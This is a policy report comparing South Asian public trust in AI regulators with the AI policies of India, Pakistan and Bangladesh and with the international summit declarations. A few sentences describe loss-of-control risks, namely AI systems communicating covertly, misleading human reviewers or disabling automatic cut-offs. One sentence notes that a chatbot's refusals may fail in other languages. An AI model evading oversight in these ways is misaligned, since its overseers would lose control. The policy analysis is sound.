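In 2025, 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI, the highest share among 25 countries, although fewer than half said they had heard of AI. A year later, people in Pakistan, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka trusted China to regulate AI more than they trusted the United States or the European Union. Both results probably reflect people's general feelings about these governments much more than anything they know about AI policy.

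### Indians' trust in their own country

Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports how much people in India trusted India, the US, China and the EU "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively".

| Regulator | A lot of trust or some | Not much trust or none | Not sure or no answer | Median trust in 25 countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own country (India) | 89% | 4% | 6% | 55% |
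| United States | 64% | 17% | 19% | 37% |
| European Union | 44% | 25% | 31% | 53% |
| China | 27% | 51% | 22% | 27% |

Indians' trust in their own country to regulate AI was also unusually strong. In India, 71% had "a lot" of trust, compared with 39% in Israel, the next highest share.

In the same interviews, only 46% of Indians said they had heard or read at least a little about AI. So at least 43% of adults (89 − 46), or nearly half of those who trusted India to regulate AI, had not said they had heard of it. The interviewer had already explained that AI learns to do human tasks such as recognising speech or pictures, but nobody can judge from that one sentence whether a government's rules work.

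Low awareness alone does not lead to high trust. In Kenya, about as few people had heard of AI as in India (48%), but only 54% trusted their own country to regulate it. In Nigeria, 61% had heard of AI and 46% trusted their own country, while 79% trusted the US and 79% trusted China. Half of Indians distrusted China, so a habit of giving favourable answers can explain only part of why 89% trusted their own country, though some may have been reluctant to criticise it in front of a stranger.

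The *AI Index Report 2026*, using Ipsos data, gives a lower figure of 65% for Indians who trust their government to regulate AI. The wording explains some of the difference. Ipsos asked whether people trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, while Pew asked whether they trust their country to regulate it effectively. An opposition voter may trust India's courts and engineers but not its ministers. She may also consider a government effective but not responsible if it blocks every deepfake and also blocks many of its critics.

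The two organisations also sampled different people. Ipsos's 2025 sample probably consisted of better-off townspeople, who may have had more specific doubts about AI. Suppose such people make up a fifth of Indian adults, and 65% of them would have told Pew that they trusted India. To reach 89% nationally, the share among everyone else would have to be:

(89 − 0.2 × 65) ÷ 0.8 = 95%

That would be close to unanimous, so the sample is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

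### China, the US and the EU

In Pew's 2026 survey, people in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Sri Lanka, Malaysia, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem trusted China to regulate AI more than they trusted the US or the EU, according to The News International. Across the seven middle-income countries where Pew asked the question, a median of 43% trusted China, 35% the US and 34% the EU. The newspaper gives no percentages for individual countries, so the Pakistani and Bangladeshi figures could be well above or below these medians.

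Indians had a very different order of preference in 2025, with the US well ahead and China last. Pew may not have asked them again in 2026. It asked the question in only 12 places that year, according to *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. Twelve places had also joined the survey since 2025, so Pew may have asked only in those, which would leave India out. Indian trust in the US may have fallen by 2026, because the US imposed tariffs of 50% on many Indian goods in August 2025.

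The spring 2026 survey also asked people what they thought of China and the US in general. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

| | Favourable view of China / US | Confidence in Xi / Trump on world affairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 90% / 15% | 83% / 12% |
| Sri Lanka | 72% / 42% | 59% / 35% |
| Bangladesh | 56% / 26% | 61% / 25% |
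| India | 23% / 45% | 25% / 39% |

In all four countries, people trust the power they like better to regulate AI. Four countries are too few to prove much, but the same link appears among individuals. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* reports that in all 25 countries surveyed in 2025, including India, people with a favourable view of China were more likely to trust it to regulate AI. The same was true of views of the US in every country surveyed except the US itself. In Turkey, 57% of people who liked the US trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those who disliked it. For China, the figures were 55% and 21%.

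Pakistanis have many reasons to like China that have nothing to do with AI. China sells Pakistan most of its imported weapons and has financed roads and power stations there. Schulman and colleagues found that 84% of Pakistanis called China a reliable partner and 36% said the same of the US. Across 17 middle-income countries, including all four in the table, a median of 75% said the US interferes in other countries' affairs, compared with 45% for China. People who worry about interference have a sensible reason to prefer China as a foreign regulator, even if they know nothing about its AI rules.

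### Whether the answers concern AI

If people were judging the regulators' records on AI, the EU should have done better in India. It adopted a comprehensive AI law in 2024, and the US had no comparable federal law, but Indians trusted the US more by 20 percentage points. One reason is that more of them were unsure about the EU. Among people who gave a view, the gap is smaller:

- United States: 64 ÷ (64 + 17) = 79%
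- European Union: 44 ÷ (44 + 25) = 64%

Only 46% of Indians said they had heard of AI, but 81% rated the US and 69% rated the EU, so many of them can't have been comparing US and EU laws. Some may still have had good reasons to prefer the US, such as thinking that light rules work better or that the US has more power over American AI companies than the EU does.

China's existing regulations are also a reason to trust it on AI. The government has binding rules for generative AI and requires labels on AI-made content, so a Pakistani lawyer worried about deepfakes could study all three systems and rank China first. Few Pakistanis are likely to have made that comparison, given that only about 15% have used AI tools.

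Poushter and colleagues found that in 19 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely to trust their own country to regulate it than people who were mainly concerned. In Greece, 51% of the excited group did, compared with 16% of the concerned group. India, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Turkey were not among the 19, and all five are among the seven countries where the fewest people had heard of AI. People who know little about AI may answer based on what they think of their government, which would explain this pattern. In India, however, trust was so high overall that there was little room for a difference between the two groups.

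People might also trust a country to regulate AI because they think it is good at building it, but the evidence for this is weaker. In Public First's June 2026 poll of 15 countries, people saw China as ahead in AI capability but did not trust it the most, according to The Next Web. China drew both strong trust and strong distrust. Outside the US, 19% of people said they did not trust an American model. The poll measured trust in AI from different countries, not trust in regulators, and it did not cover Pakistan or Bangladesh.

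Trust that depends on liking a country can change quickly. In 20 countries that Pew has surveyed every year since 2023, the median share with a favourable view of China rose from 32% to 46% by 2026, while the share for the US fell from 58% to 36%. None of these countries is in South Asia, but opinion there can shift just as fast. ThePrint reports that favourable views of India fell by 15 points in Bangladesh between 2024 and 2026 and rose by 14 points in Sri Lanka. A border clash or a change of government could therefore affect which regulator people trust, even if no country changes its AI rules.

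### Party support and religious minorities

In most of the countries Pew surveyed in 2025, supporters of the governing party were more likely than others to trust their country to regulate AI. In the US, for example, 54% of Republicans and people who lean Republican did, compared with 36% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic.

Party support alone can't explain why 89% of Indian adults trust India to regulate AI. Suppose half of adults support the governing parties, which is more than those parties' share of the vote in 2024, and that all of these supporters trust India on AI. To reach 89%, 78% of the other half would have to trust it too. The word "country" in Pew's question probably raised the figure, because people can trust India while disliking whoever governs it.

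We can infer much less about religious minorities from the national figure. Muslims make up about 14% of Indians. If they answered like everyone else, 89% of them trusted India to regulate AI, but if all of the 11% of adults who did not express trust were Muslims, only about a fifth of Muslims did. Only 4% of adults said they had little or no trust, so at most about 29% of Muslims can have said so (4 ÷ 14). This limit covers only what people told the interviewer, and members of a minority may be especially wary of criticising the state to a stranger.

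Indian Muslims see China more favourably than Hindus do, according to ThePrint. More of them also view Pakistan favourably, though still only 21%, compared with 6% of Hindus. If liking a country leads people to trust it to regulate AI, Indian Muslims should trust China to do so somewhat more than Hindus do. Pew could check this with its 2025 Indian data. The same comparison would be harder in Bangladesh, because Pew's sample there includes too few Hindus.

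### Trust in companies

In 2026, 74% of Ipsos's Indian respondents trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data, and 63% said they used what AI produced without checking it. About 80% of the same respondents trusted AI not to discriminate, so 74% is not especially high for this panel.

It also seems to conflict with another survey, in which nearly all Indian respondents worried about how organisations handle their data. The surveys covered different people, but someone could hold both views, for example by trusting their bank's app while worrying about the dozens of shops and delivery firms that have their phone number. The question about companies in general does not show which ones respondents had in mind.

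The 63% is a poor measure of trust, because people have various reasons for not checking a chatbot's output. Some output, such as a birthday message, doesn't need checking. A shopkeeper who copies a chatbot's answer into his tax return takes a real risk, perhaps because he is in a hurry. A man who asks a chatbot to translate a letter from his bank because he can't read English has no way to judge the translation. He depends on the company to have tested its product and on a regulator to make sure that it did. Heavy unchecked use is therefore a reason to regulate companies more carefully, even if their customers are content.

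The 74% of Indian respondents who trusted companies to protect customers' data is higher than the 65% who trusted the government to regulate AI, but this doesn't show that Indians trust companies more than their government. Ipsos changed its Indian sample between the two surveys, and protecting customers' data is a different task from regulating a technology.

### What this trust permits

India's government can reasonably treat the 89% as public permission to start regulating AI. It could set up a regulator, pass binding rules or pay for tests of AI systems without first convincing people that the state should be involved. Trust would probably also help it enforce the rules. For example, a woman who gets a call in her son's cloned voice is more likely to report it if she expects someone to act.

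The figure does not show what rules people want. Pew did not mention strict or light regulation, so ministers could cite the result to support either licensing every large AI model or leaving companies alone. The figure also does not justify every power that officials might claim in the name of AI. Someone who trusts India to deal with deepfakes may still object to a police inspector taking down a cartoon of the prime minister.

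High trust is also weak evidence that people accept the dangers of AI. Nearly half of the Indians who trusted their country to regulate the technology did not say they had heard of AI, so they can hardly have weighed its risks. Even a government they trust would have to explain those risks before they could agree to them.

Trust can even make people less safe if the government does little to regulate AI. People who believe that officials have AI under control may take fewer precautions and make fewer complaints, so ministers would hear less about the harm. Such a government should not assume that few complaints mean little harm, and should look for problems itself, for example by checking how many fraud cases involve cloned voices.

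Respondents in Pakistan, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka preferred China among the three outside powers Pew asked them to rate. Pew did not ask whether any of the three should have a say over AI in the respondent's own country, so the preference does not justify governments in copying Chinese rules. A Pakistani may think China the best of the three and still want parliament in Islamabad to decide. The ranking is more useful as a warning that people may judge a proposed rule by the country it comes from. Many Pakistanis would probably be suspicious of a rule they knew was American, and many Indians would probably be suspicious of the same rule if they thought it was Chinese.

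## What national policies in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh address

India and Pakistan each adopted a national AI policy in 2025, but neither has the force of law, and Bangladesh still had only a draft in July 2026. The Indian policy lists loss of control among the main risks of AI, although few Indians seem to bring it up themselves. Both policies leave out job losses, which worry many Indians, and neither mentions offence to religion.

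### India's guidelines

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) launched its *India AI Governance Guidelines* on 5 November 2025 (Press Information Bureau, 2025). A committee led by Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras, wrote them. The guidelines are advice to companies, ministries and regulators, so no court can fine a company for ignoring them (MeitY, 2025). Their seven principles include human oversight, fairness and accountability. Another principle, "Innovation over Restraint", puts responsible innovation ahead of caution when all else is equal.

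The committee wants regulators to govern uses of AI, not the underlying technology. For example, the central bank would oversee banks' lending software. MeitY is in overall charge. A new AI Governance Group, chaired by the government's principal scientific adviser, would coordinate the ministries and regulators, and an expert committee would advise the group.

In the short term, the government is to set up these bodies, develop its own way to classify AI risks and encourage companies to make voluntary commitments. Common standards, changes to existing laws and a national database of AI incidents come next, and new laws may follow if new risks appear. The action plan gives no dates for these steps.

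The national database of AI harms could be very useful, because Indian police seldom record whether a fraudster used AI. Individuals, companies and regulators would report harms to local databases, which the national one could search. If bank customers reported calls in cloned voices, officials could begin to count them. But companies could choose whether to report, and the only incentives are confidentiality and freedom from penalties, which might not persuade a firm whose product had failed badly.

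The guidelines have no budget of their own. Money for AI safety comes from the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme. The cabinet approved ₹103.7 billion (about $1.25 billion) for the mission in March 2024, with about 44% for computing power, 8.5% for skills and only 0.2%, or ₹205 million, for "Safe and Trusted AI".

By August 2025, the mission was offering developers more than 38,000 specialised processors at subsidised rates. MeitY also reports that India's skills programmes support over 500 doctoral students, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates. These programmes train people to build AI, but they do little for workers who lose their jobs to it, such as call-centre agents.

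The government's progress on the new institutions is less clear. In February 2026 the Press Information Bureau (2026) still listed the Governance Group and the expert committee as bodies the guidelines recommend, but it listed the AI Safety Institute, which already existed, in the same way. The government has moved fastest on deepfakes, where binding rules on labels and takedowns took effect the same month.

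### India's AI Safety Institute

MeitY announced the AI Safety Institute in January 2025 as part of the IndiaAI Mission. The committee suggests a hub-and-spoke model, in which a central office coordinates research at universities and other partners. MeitY expects the institute to:

- test AI systems and assess their risks;
- draft standards and testing methods;
- advise the Governance Group, regulators and companies;
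- forecast the effects of AI on privacy, labour and competition, among other subjects;
- train officials and represent India in international forums.

The institute has no enforcement powers. If it found that a popular chatbot readily wrote scripts for "digital arrest" frauds, it could publish guidance and tell MeitY, but it could not order the company to fix the chatbot or demand access to the next version before release. An official with legal powers would have to do that, and the committee admits that it is unclear how India's main technology law, from 2000, applies to modern AI systems.

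Research under the mission has so far focused on everyday harms. Its subjects include reducing bias, protecting privacy, explaining AI decisions and "machine unlearning" (making a model forget particular data). In October 2025 the mission selected five more projects. Three were on detecting deepfakes and other forgeries, one on gender bias in AI for farming, and one on a tool for testing the security of language models.

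This work fits Indians' worries about fraud and fakes fairly well. It is less like the work of Britain's institute, which tests the most capable models for dangerous abilities. The Indian institute's suggested functions don't mention tests for help with biological weapons or for attempts to escape human control, although "test and evaluate AI systems for risks" is broad enough to include both. Money would limit such tests in any case. Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its institute, roughly 50 times the original budget for "Safe and Trusted AI".

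### Pakistan's policy

Pakistan published a draft AI policy in May 2023 and approved the final version in July 2025, according to *Pakistan's National AI Policy 2025* (2025), an overview by the accountants' institute ICMA. The Ministry of IT & Telecom's *National Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025) is mostly a plan for training people and building an AI industry. In it, the government often uses the word "mandate", for example for impact assessments of powerful AI systems, and promises penalties. But the document is a statement of policy, so companies will have no new legal duties until parliament or a regulator creates them.

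An AI Council, chaired by the IT minister, is to direct the work. Its members include senior federal and provincial officials and one expert each from academia, industry, civil society and citizen advocacy groups. A separate AI Directorate would write the rules on responsible use. The ministry wants to place it under a national data protection commission, but that commission depends on a data protection law that was still a draft in 2025. The Pakistan Digital Authority, created by a 2025 act of parliament, already has a role in AI oversight and standards, according to the OECD. It could end up doing the Directorate's job or competing with it.

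The policy gives no total budget. An AI fund would receive at least 30% of the research money held by Ignite, a state technology fund. The policy also sets targets and limits for two kinds of grant, which together imply a yearly maximum:

- 400 AI projects × 1 million rupees = 400 million rupees
- 200 theses and research papers × 200,000 rupees = 40 million rupees
- Total: 440 million rupees, or about $1.6 million

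Some targets in Pakistan's national AI policy contradict each other. The best-known is to train a million people in AI skills by 2027, as Arab News' *Pakistan unveils national AI policy to boost innovation, jobs and ethical governance* (2025) reports. But the policy also promises to train 200,000 people a year. At that rate, a programme starting in late 2025 would reach a million in 2030, the date given in MEA Tech Watch's *Pakistan Launches National AI Policy 2025 with Goal to Train One Million* (2025). One section of the policy also sets a target of 20 companies testing AI under a regulator's supervision by 2027, while another sets it at 50.

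One of the ministry's targets is to make 90% of Pakistanis with internet access aware of AI by 2026, through a campaign in national and regional languages. This looks very ambitious, given how few Pakistanis use AI tools.

There is little evidence of what the government has carried out. In October 2025, MEA Tech Watch reported that the ministry was forming the AI Council and setting up research centres in major cities.

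### Bangladesh's draft

Bangladesh has been trying to write an AI policy for years. *Bangladesh's AI Moment* (Wasif, 2026) reports that almost nothing came of a strategy drafted in 2019–20. A 2024 draft, which proposed a national centre and an advisory council for AI, was still unfinished when the government fell that August. *National AI Policy to Be Finalized Ahead of Election* (DigiBanglaTech, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the interim government's top IT official promised a new policy before the February election. The interim government published a draft for 2026–2030 in January but did not finish it in time.

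Bangladesh's elected government seems to have started over on an AI policy, or at least to describe its work that way. In July 2026 an adviser to the prime minister said the government was "planning to prepare" a policy, according to The Daily Star's *AI policy* (2026). Three days later the IT minister told a conference in Shanghai that Bangladesh was formulating a "human-centric" policy (The Financial Express' *Bangladesh drafting human-centric AI policy* (2026)). Bangladesh has moved faster at the UN. In October the Human Rights Council adopted an AI resolution that Bangladesh had led, according to bdnews24.com.

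The January draft goes further than either neighbour's policy. Hasan reports in *Draft AI policy targets innovation, better public services* that it sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The top level covers prohibited uses, such as social scoring, in which the state rates citizens by their behaviour. High-risk uses, such as credit checks and policing, would need an impact assessment and strict human oversight. The organisation using a high-risk system would be liable for any harm the system caused, even if the harm was unintended. A permanent AI law would replace the policy in 2030.

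Much of this depends on bodies that did not exist in January. Wasif points out that the agency meant to coordinate the policy was not yet operating, and that the independent committee meant to audit AI systems needed an act of parliament that nobody had drafted. The draft proposes seven regulatory bodies in all (Chowdhury and Das, 2026, *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*).

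An innovation fund would provide 2 to 2.5 billion taka (about $16 million to $20 million) by 2030 for research and new products. According to the draft, automation could threaten 5.38 million low-skilled jobs by 2041. Even if the government spent the whole fund on retraining instead, it would have at most 465 taka (less than $4) for each of those jobs.

### Seven risks in the three documents

In the table, "named" means the document mentions the danger. "Met" means it also proposes a specific measure, whether or not anyone has carried it out. Numbers in brackets refer to sections of the Indian and Pakistani documents. The last column is based on the accounts by Hasan and Wasif, and "not reported" means neither account describes anything on the subject.

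| Risk | India | Pakistan | Bangladesh (January 2026 draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Absent, though the Safety Institute is to forecast effects on labour (2.6) | Absent, though there are large skills programmes (2.1) | Met: AI lessons from grade 8, retraining (Hasan) |
| Fraud and deepfakes | Met: police training (2.2), standards for identifying AI content (2.3) | Absent by name; guidelines to come on disinformation and fake news (3.7) | Deepfakes met: ban on those meant to disrupt elections (Hasan); fraud not reported |
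| Bias | Met: test data (2.1), fairness tools (2.6) | Met: audits by outsiders (3.2) | Met: audits by an independent committee (Hasan) |
| Privacy | Met: existing law (2.3), data sharing by consent (2.4) | Met: access controls and security audits (3.5) | Met: ban on mass surveillance, link to a data protection law (Wasif) |
| Religious or cultural harm | Religion absent; culture met: local datasets (2.1) | Religion absent; cultural identity named (objectives, pillar 4) | Religion not reported; culture met: a Bangla language model (Hasan) |
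| Misuse for weapons | Named: autonomous weapons (2.4) | Absent | Met: ban on AI-enabled weapons (Wasif) |
| Loss of control | Met: human review, automatic cut-offs, monitoring (2.4) | Absent by name, but human oversight and checks on advanced models (3.2) | Not reported by name, but human oversight of high-risk uses (Hasan) |

India's committee warns of "loss of control over AI systems, which could disrupt public order and safety". It also mentions that advanced systems might create covert ways to communicate and work together. Its main remedy is to have people review critical decisions before they take effect. Where software acts too fast for that, as in automated share trading, a "circuit breaker" would stop it automatically.

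These safeguards are sensible for a power grid or a stock exchange, but they would do much less against an AI system that could mislead its reviewers or disable the circuit breaker. Researchers who study loss of control worry most about this case.

Pakistan's policy never uses the phrase, but it makes a potentially stronger promise to require evaluations of "high-impact AI systems, like advanced models" throughout their working life. But American and Chinese companies build the most advanced models Pakistanis use, and without a law, the ministry can't make those companies comply.

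The weapons row needs similar caution because a civilian ministry's policy may not bind Bangladesh's armed forces, so the ban could cover very little.

All three documents cover privacy and bias in some detail, but the protections they set out may still be weak. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on Digital Policy Reforms in Bangladesh* objects that the country's 2025 data ordinances exempt much of the public administration and could legitimise state surveillance. If so, the ordinances would leave officials plenty of room for the mass surveillance that Bangladesh's draft policy bans.

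### How the public took part

India published the first draft of its AI governance guidelines on 6 January 2025 and received more than 2,500 submissions, according to AZB & Partners' *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines With Deliberate Focus On Enabling Innovation* (2025). They came from government bodies, universities, think tanks, industry associations, companies and individuals. MeitY does not give the number from each group, so the guidelines do not show whether companies or individuals sent most of the submissions.

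The news report *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025) calls the final version "a significantly changed revision". It is hard to know how much the public comments contributed, because the guidelines don't link any change to a submission. MeitY also appointed a new committee to review the comments, and it could have changed the text for its own reasons. Three of the committee's eleven named members, including Ravindran, had worked on the first draft, so they were partly reviewing criticism of their own work.

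In Pakistan, the Digital Rights Foundation, which runs a helpline for victims of online abuse, sent comments on the draft national AI policy in July 2023. In *DRF Analyses Pakistans National AI Policy 2025* (2026), the foundation writes that its earlier analysis "remains relevant" to the final text, which suggests that the ministry left at least some of its concerns unresolved. The draft reserved a quota of training places for marginalised women and people with disabilities, according to the International Bar Association's *Pakistan's Draft National AI Policy*. The final version promises them special courses and a gender perspective but no quota, and there is no record of who wanted it removed.

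The chair of the committee that drafted Pakistan's AI policy recalled in The Express Tribune (2025) that members had debated how far to regulate AI and how to make the policy fair. One member from Balochistan, the country's poorest province, said the policy would matter "when our girls can code in Khuzdar". Like this remark, the policy generally treats AI as an opportunity.

Most members of the Indian and Pakistani committees were listed as officials, academics or people from the technology industry. No member of either committee was listed as affiliated with a trade union or religious body. Bangladesh's drafters included a researcher who had studied AI in the country's gig economy, according to SOAS, the London university where she did her doctorate.

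Bangladesh invited comments on its draft national AI policy through a website in late January 2026, about two weeks before a national election (DigiBanglaTech's *Draft National AI Policy Released for Public Review and Feedback* (2026)). Nearly half of Bangladeshis are offline, and many of the rest were probably preoccupied with the election. The 2024 draft had also drawn little attention, according to The Daily Star's opinion piece *National AI Policy must address vulnerabilities of artificial intelligence*, which blames political upheaval and a general lack of public interest.

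UNDP's *AI and Human Development* (2026) is a better source on Bangladeshi opinion, but it was published on 18 February, too late for the January draft. It uses focus groups to explore how different communities understand AI. In-person focus groups can reach people who would never fill in a form on a government website, so the new government could use the study when it revises the policy.

Language also kept many people out of the discussion. India's guidelines and Pakistan's policy are long documents in technical English. The Press Information Bureau produced a summary of the Indian guidelines in Hindi and Urdu, but only after the final version came out, too late for readers to influence it.

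### Where the policies and public worries differ

Policy lags furthest behind the public on jobs. Many Indian internet users fear for their own jobs, but MeitY's committee expects AI to raise productivity and create jobs, and its six categories of risk don't include job losses. CeRAI's *AI Governance In South Asia* has a section on the region's workers, so Ravindran, who heads the research centre, evidently knows about the issue. Pakistan's ministry likewise treats skills as a source of economic growth. Training may help new graduates find work, but neither policy offers income support or retraining to people who lose their jobs to AI.

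Bangladesh's draft is the exception, but it concentrates on garment workers. It lists 2.7 million of their jobs, or 60.8%, as at risk. These figures match a study of factory automation that a government programme published several years before ChatGPT, so they don't measure the threat from generative AI. The public seems worried about work of all kinds, though. The newspaper Naya Diganta (2026) reports deep concern about data security and the future of the labour market. It also reports that experts doubt the country has the trained staff to carry out an AI policy.

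Pakistan's AI policy falls further short on fraud than India's guidelines do. Many Pakistanis worry about scams, but the policy doesn't mention them, perhaps because cybercrime law already covers fraud. Police still need training to recognise cloned voices, and India's guidelines call for it.

Neither finished policy mentions religion, but without surveys of religious objections to AI, we can't tell whether governments are ignoring a widespread worry. Officials may also have good reasons to avoid the subject. A rule against chatbots that misquote scripture would require the state to decide which reading is correct, and in Pakistan it could add to existing pressure over blasphemy. AI companies could instead reduce misquotation by having their chatbots look up verses in texts that believers accept.

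Policymakers pay more attention to bias and loss of control than the public does. Most of Ipsos's Indian panel trusted AI not to discriminate, but the committee raises bias repeatedly. It is right to do so, because people who are denied a loan or a job interview by a biased system seldom find out about the bias. Loss of control probably entered the guidelines through experts too, since the committee drew its risk categories from a literature review. The commitment is fragile because voters don't visibly demand it, and few people would notice if a later version dropped it.

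The committee's method could lead regulators to give loss of control lower priority. It wants India's risk framework to rest on evidence of harm, and tells regulators to prioritize harm that is "real and present". This works well for fraud, which has thousands of victims to count, but a database of past incidents is a poor guide to a disaster that has never happened, such as loss of control.

The region's governments and public opinion surveys don't address human extinction. The Indian guidelines mention experts who expect AI to outperform people in fields such as scientific research within a decade, and cite a large survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. They omit the survey's finding that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Neither finished policy discusses AI-assisted biological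 weapons or the part AI could play in a nuclear crisis between India and Pakistan, and no published poll of people in the region seems to cover either topic.

### The argument over a general AI law

Of the three governments, only India's argues against passing a general AI law for now. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) holds that existing laws cover many of the harms. For example, impersonating someone with a deepfake can be prosecuted as cheating, and a company that exaggerates what its AI can do breaks consumer law. The ministry's committee also worries that licences and mandatory approvals would burden a young industry, and that fixed rules would soon be out of date. It notes that India has limited regulatory capacity and no single regulator for new technologies. Voluntary commitments could show what works, and the government could later make the useful ones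 compulsory.

Bangladesh's experience gives some support to the point about capacity. Chowdhury and Das compare ambitious AI rules in developing countries to a five-star airport with no roads leading to it. Ashraful Goni, a Bangladeshi academic in New York, praised the January draft's attention to rights. But he told Hasan that impact assessments and central oversight could heavily burden new companies if the state lacks technical skill.

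Critics of light regulation can reply that existing laws have large gaps, and MeitY's committee itself points out some of them. For example, India bans tests to determine the sex of a foetus because some parents abort girls. The committee warns that people could use AI that reads medical scans to get around the ban, and wants the government to review the law.

The committee's list of laws against biased hiring software has another gap. The four laws it names cover disability, transgender people, pay and equal treatment of women, and certain castes and tribes. None would help a Muslim applicant whom the software rejected because of his name.

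Voluntary rules also put careful companies at a disadvantage. If one firm spends six months testing a product and its rival skips the tests, the rival reaches customers first. Voluntary measures have already shown their limits in India, where the government took two years to replace non-binding guidance on labelling deepfakes with binding rules. Deepfakes harmed people during those two years, although supporters of MeitY's approach could fairly call the change proof that it works, because the state became stricter when it had to. But a gradual approach is much riskier where a first failure could be catastrophic.

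Some critics want fuller regulation. The Daily Star's opinion piece compared Bangladesh's 2024 draft unfavourably with the EU's AI Act and China's rules. But a country with few inspectors could pass a narrower law. India could require only the handful of companies with the most capable models to report serious incidents and let the AI Safety Institute test their models. A start-up in Bengaluru that builds a crop-disease app would have no new paperwork, and the institute would need perhaps dozens of skilled staff instead of thousands. MeitY has strong objections to a law that covers every AI product, but they hardly apply to one this narrow.

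## Uptake and legitimacy of the international AI safety agenda

India has signed four of the five main declarations from the AI summits. Bangladesh has signed one, which does not contain the word "safety", and Pakistan has signed none. When India hosted the summit in February 2026, it moved the agenda away from severe risk and towards the spread of AI in poorer countries. South Asian writers disagree about whether this was an improvement.

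### Signatures and seats

The signatories below come mainly from the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) and the New Delhi text of the AI Impact Summit (2026). The last column is a count by Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India.

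| Declaration | Signatories | India | Pakistan | Bangladesh | References to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | No | No | 15 |
| Seoul (leaders), May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | No | No | No | 14 |
| Seoul (ministers), May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | No | Not counted |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Yes | No | No | 6 |
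| New Delhi, February 2026 | 92 countries, the EU and a UN farming fund | Yes | No | Yes | 0 |

India made substantial commitments on paper when it signed the early international statements on AI safety. The Bletchley text mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning loss of control. In Seoul, India's minister agreed to help determine when a model's risks become unacceptable without safeguards, according to Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*. India's national guidelines are voluntary, so they do not bind any company to that commitment.

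IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that Bangladesh signed the declaration a few days late, between 21 and 24 February. It had held a general election less than two weeks earlier. Bhutan, the Maldives, Nepal and Sri Lanka also signed. Pakistan did not, which may reflect its relations with India, the host, more than any view of AI, since the two countries had fought nine months earlier.

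More than 30 countries and organisations nominate members to the advisory panel that comments on drafts of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). India has a seat, as does Ireland, with about 5 million people, but Pakistan and Bangladesh, with 432 million between them, do not. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page, the seats went to the 30 nations Britain had invited to its 2023 summit, plus the UN, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

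No South Asian country was a founding member of the network of government AI safety institutes. India announced its own institute two months after the network's launch, and Pakistan and Bangladesh have no national institute that tests the most capable models. A country without such an institute has little to contribute to joint tests, even if the members welcome its participation.

The UN has been more open. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members serve until February 2029 and publish a report every year (Minkara, 2026). Members serve independently of their governments (Dawn, *UN unveils independent panel on AI*, 2026). They include Balaraman Ravindran of India and Bilal Mateen of Pakistan (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Preliminary Report*, July 2026). The first UN dialogue on AI governance, where every member state can speak,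 was also planned for July 2026.

Ravindran also led the committee that wrote India's AI guidelines and held India's seat on the advisory panel for the first *International AI Safety Report*. A large part of the region's scientific advice to these bodies comes from one person, though his expertise is not in doubt.

South Asian governments have raised different dangers at international meetings. At the Paris summit, which he co-chaired, India's Prime Minister Narendra Modi called job losses AI's most feared disruption and argued that technology changes work without abolishing it. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, said that autonomous munitions had been used in that year's fighting with India and warned of a new arms race. Bangladesh led a resolution on AI at the Human Rights Council.

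### How New Delhi changed the agenda

Earlier summits had mostly focused on how to develop the most capable models safely, while India's focused on how farmers, patients and schoolchildren could benefit from models that already exist. Of the seven working groups that Singh and colleagues describe, only one dealt with "safe and trusted AI", while others covered subjects such as skills, science and access to computing power. According to *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026), the event was also far bigger than its predecessors, with about 600,000 recorded participants compared with about 100 at Bletchley.

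The declaration says almost nothing about severe risk. Its section on "Secure and Trusted AI" says it is important to understand AI's "potential security aspects" and endorses voluntary measures led by industry. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration. The text does not mention biological weapons or loss of control, or use the words "risk" or "harm".

The declaration doesn't mention fraud, deepfakes or discrimination either. It mentions retraining workers "for a future AI driven economy" but not job losses. India therefore replaced a text about distant dangers with one about benefits, rather than one about the dangers its own people worry about.

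Some work on safety continued elsewhere. The working group on trusted AI proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of tools for testing AI systems in poorer countries. The declaration recognises a similar project, the "Trusted AI Commons". Thirteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and India's Sarvam AI, also promised to publish anonymous data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in neglected languages. This testing matters for safety because a chatbot that refuses to write a fraud script in English might still write one in Bengali.

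In return for the mild wording, India got the United States and Britain to sign in New Delhi after both had refused in Paris. China and Russia also signed. Sharma (2026), in *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines*, counts these signatures among the summit's successes, along with its support for open-source software and for spreading AI widely, but admits that bringing so many governments together made the text broad and generic.

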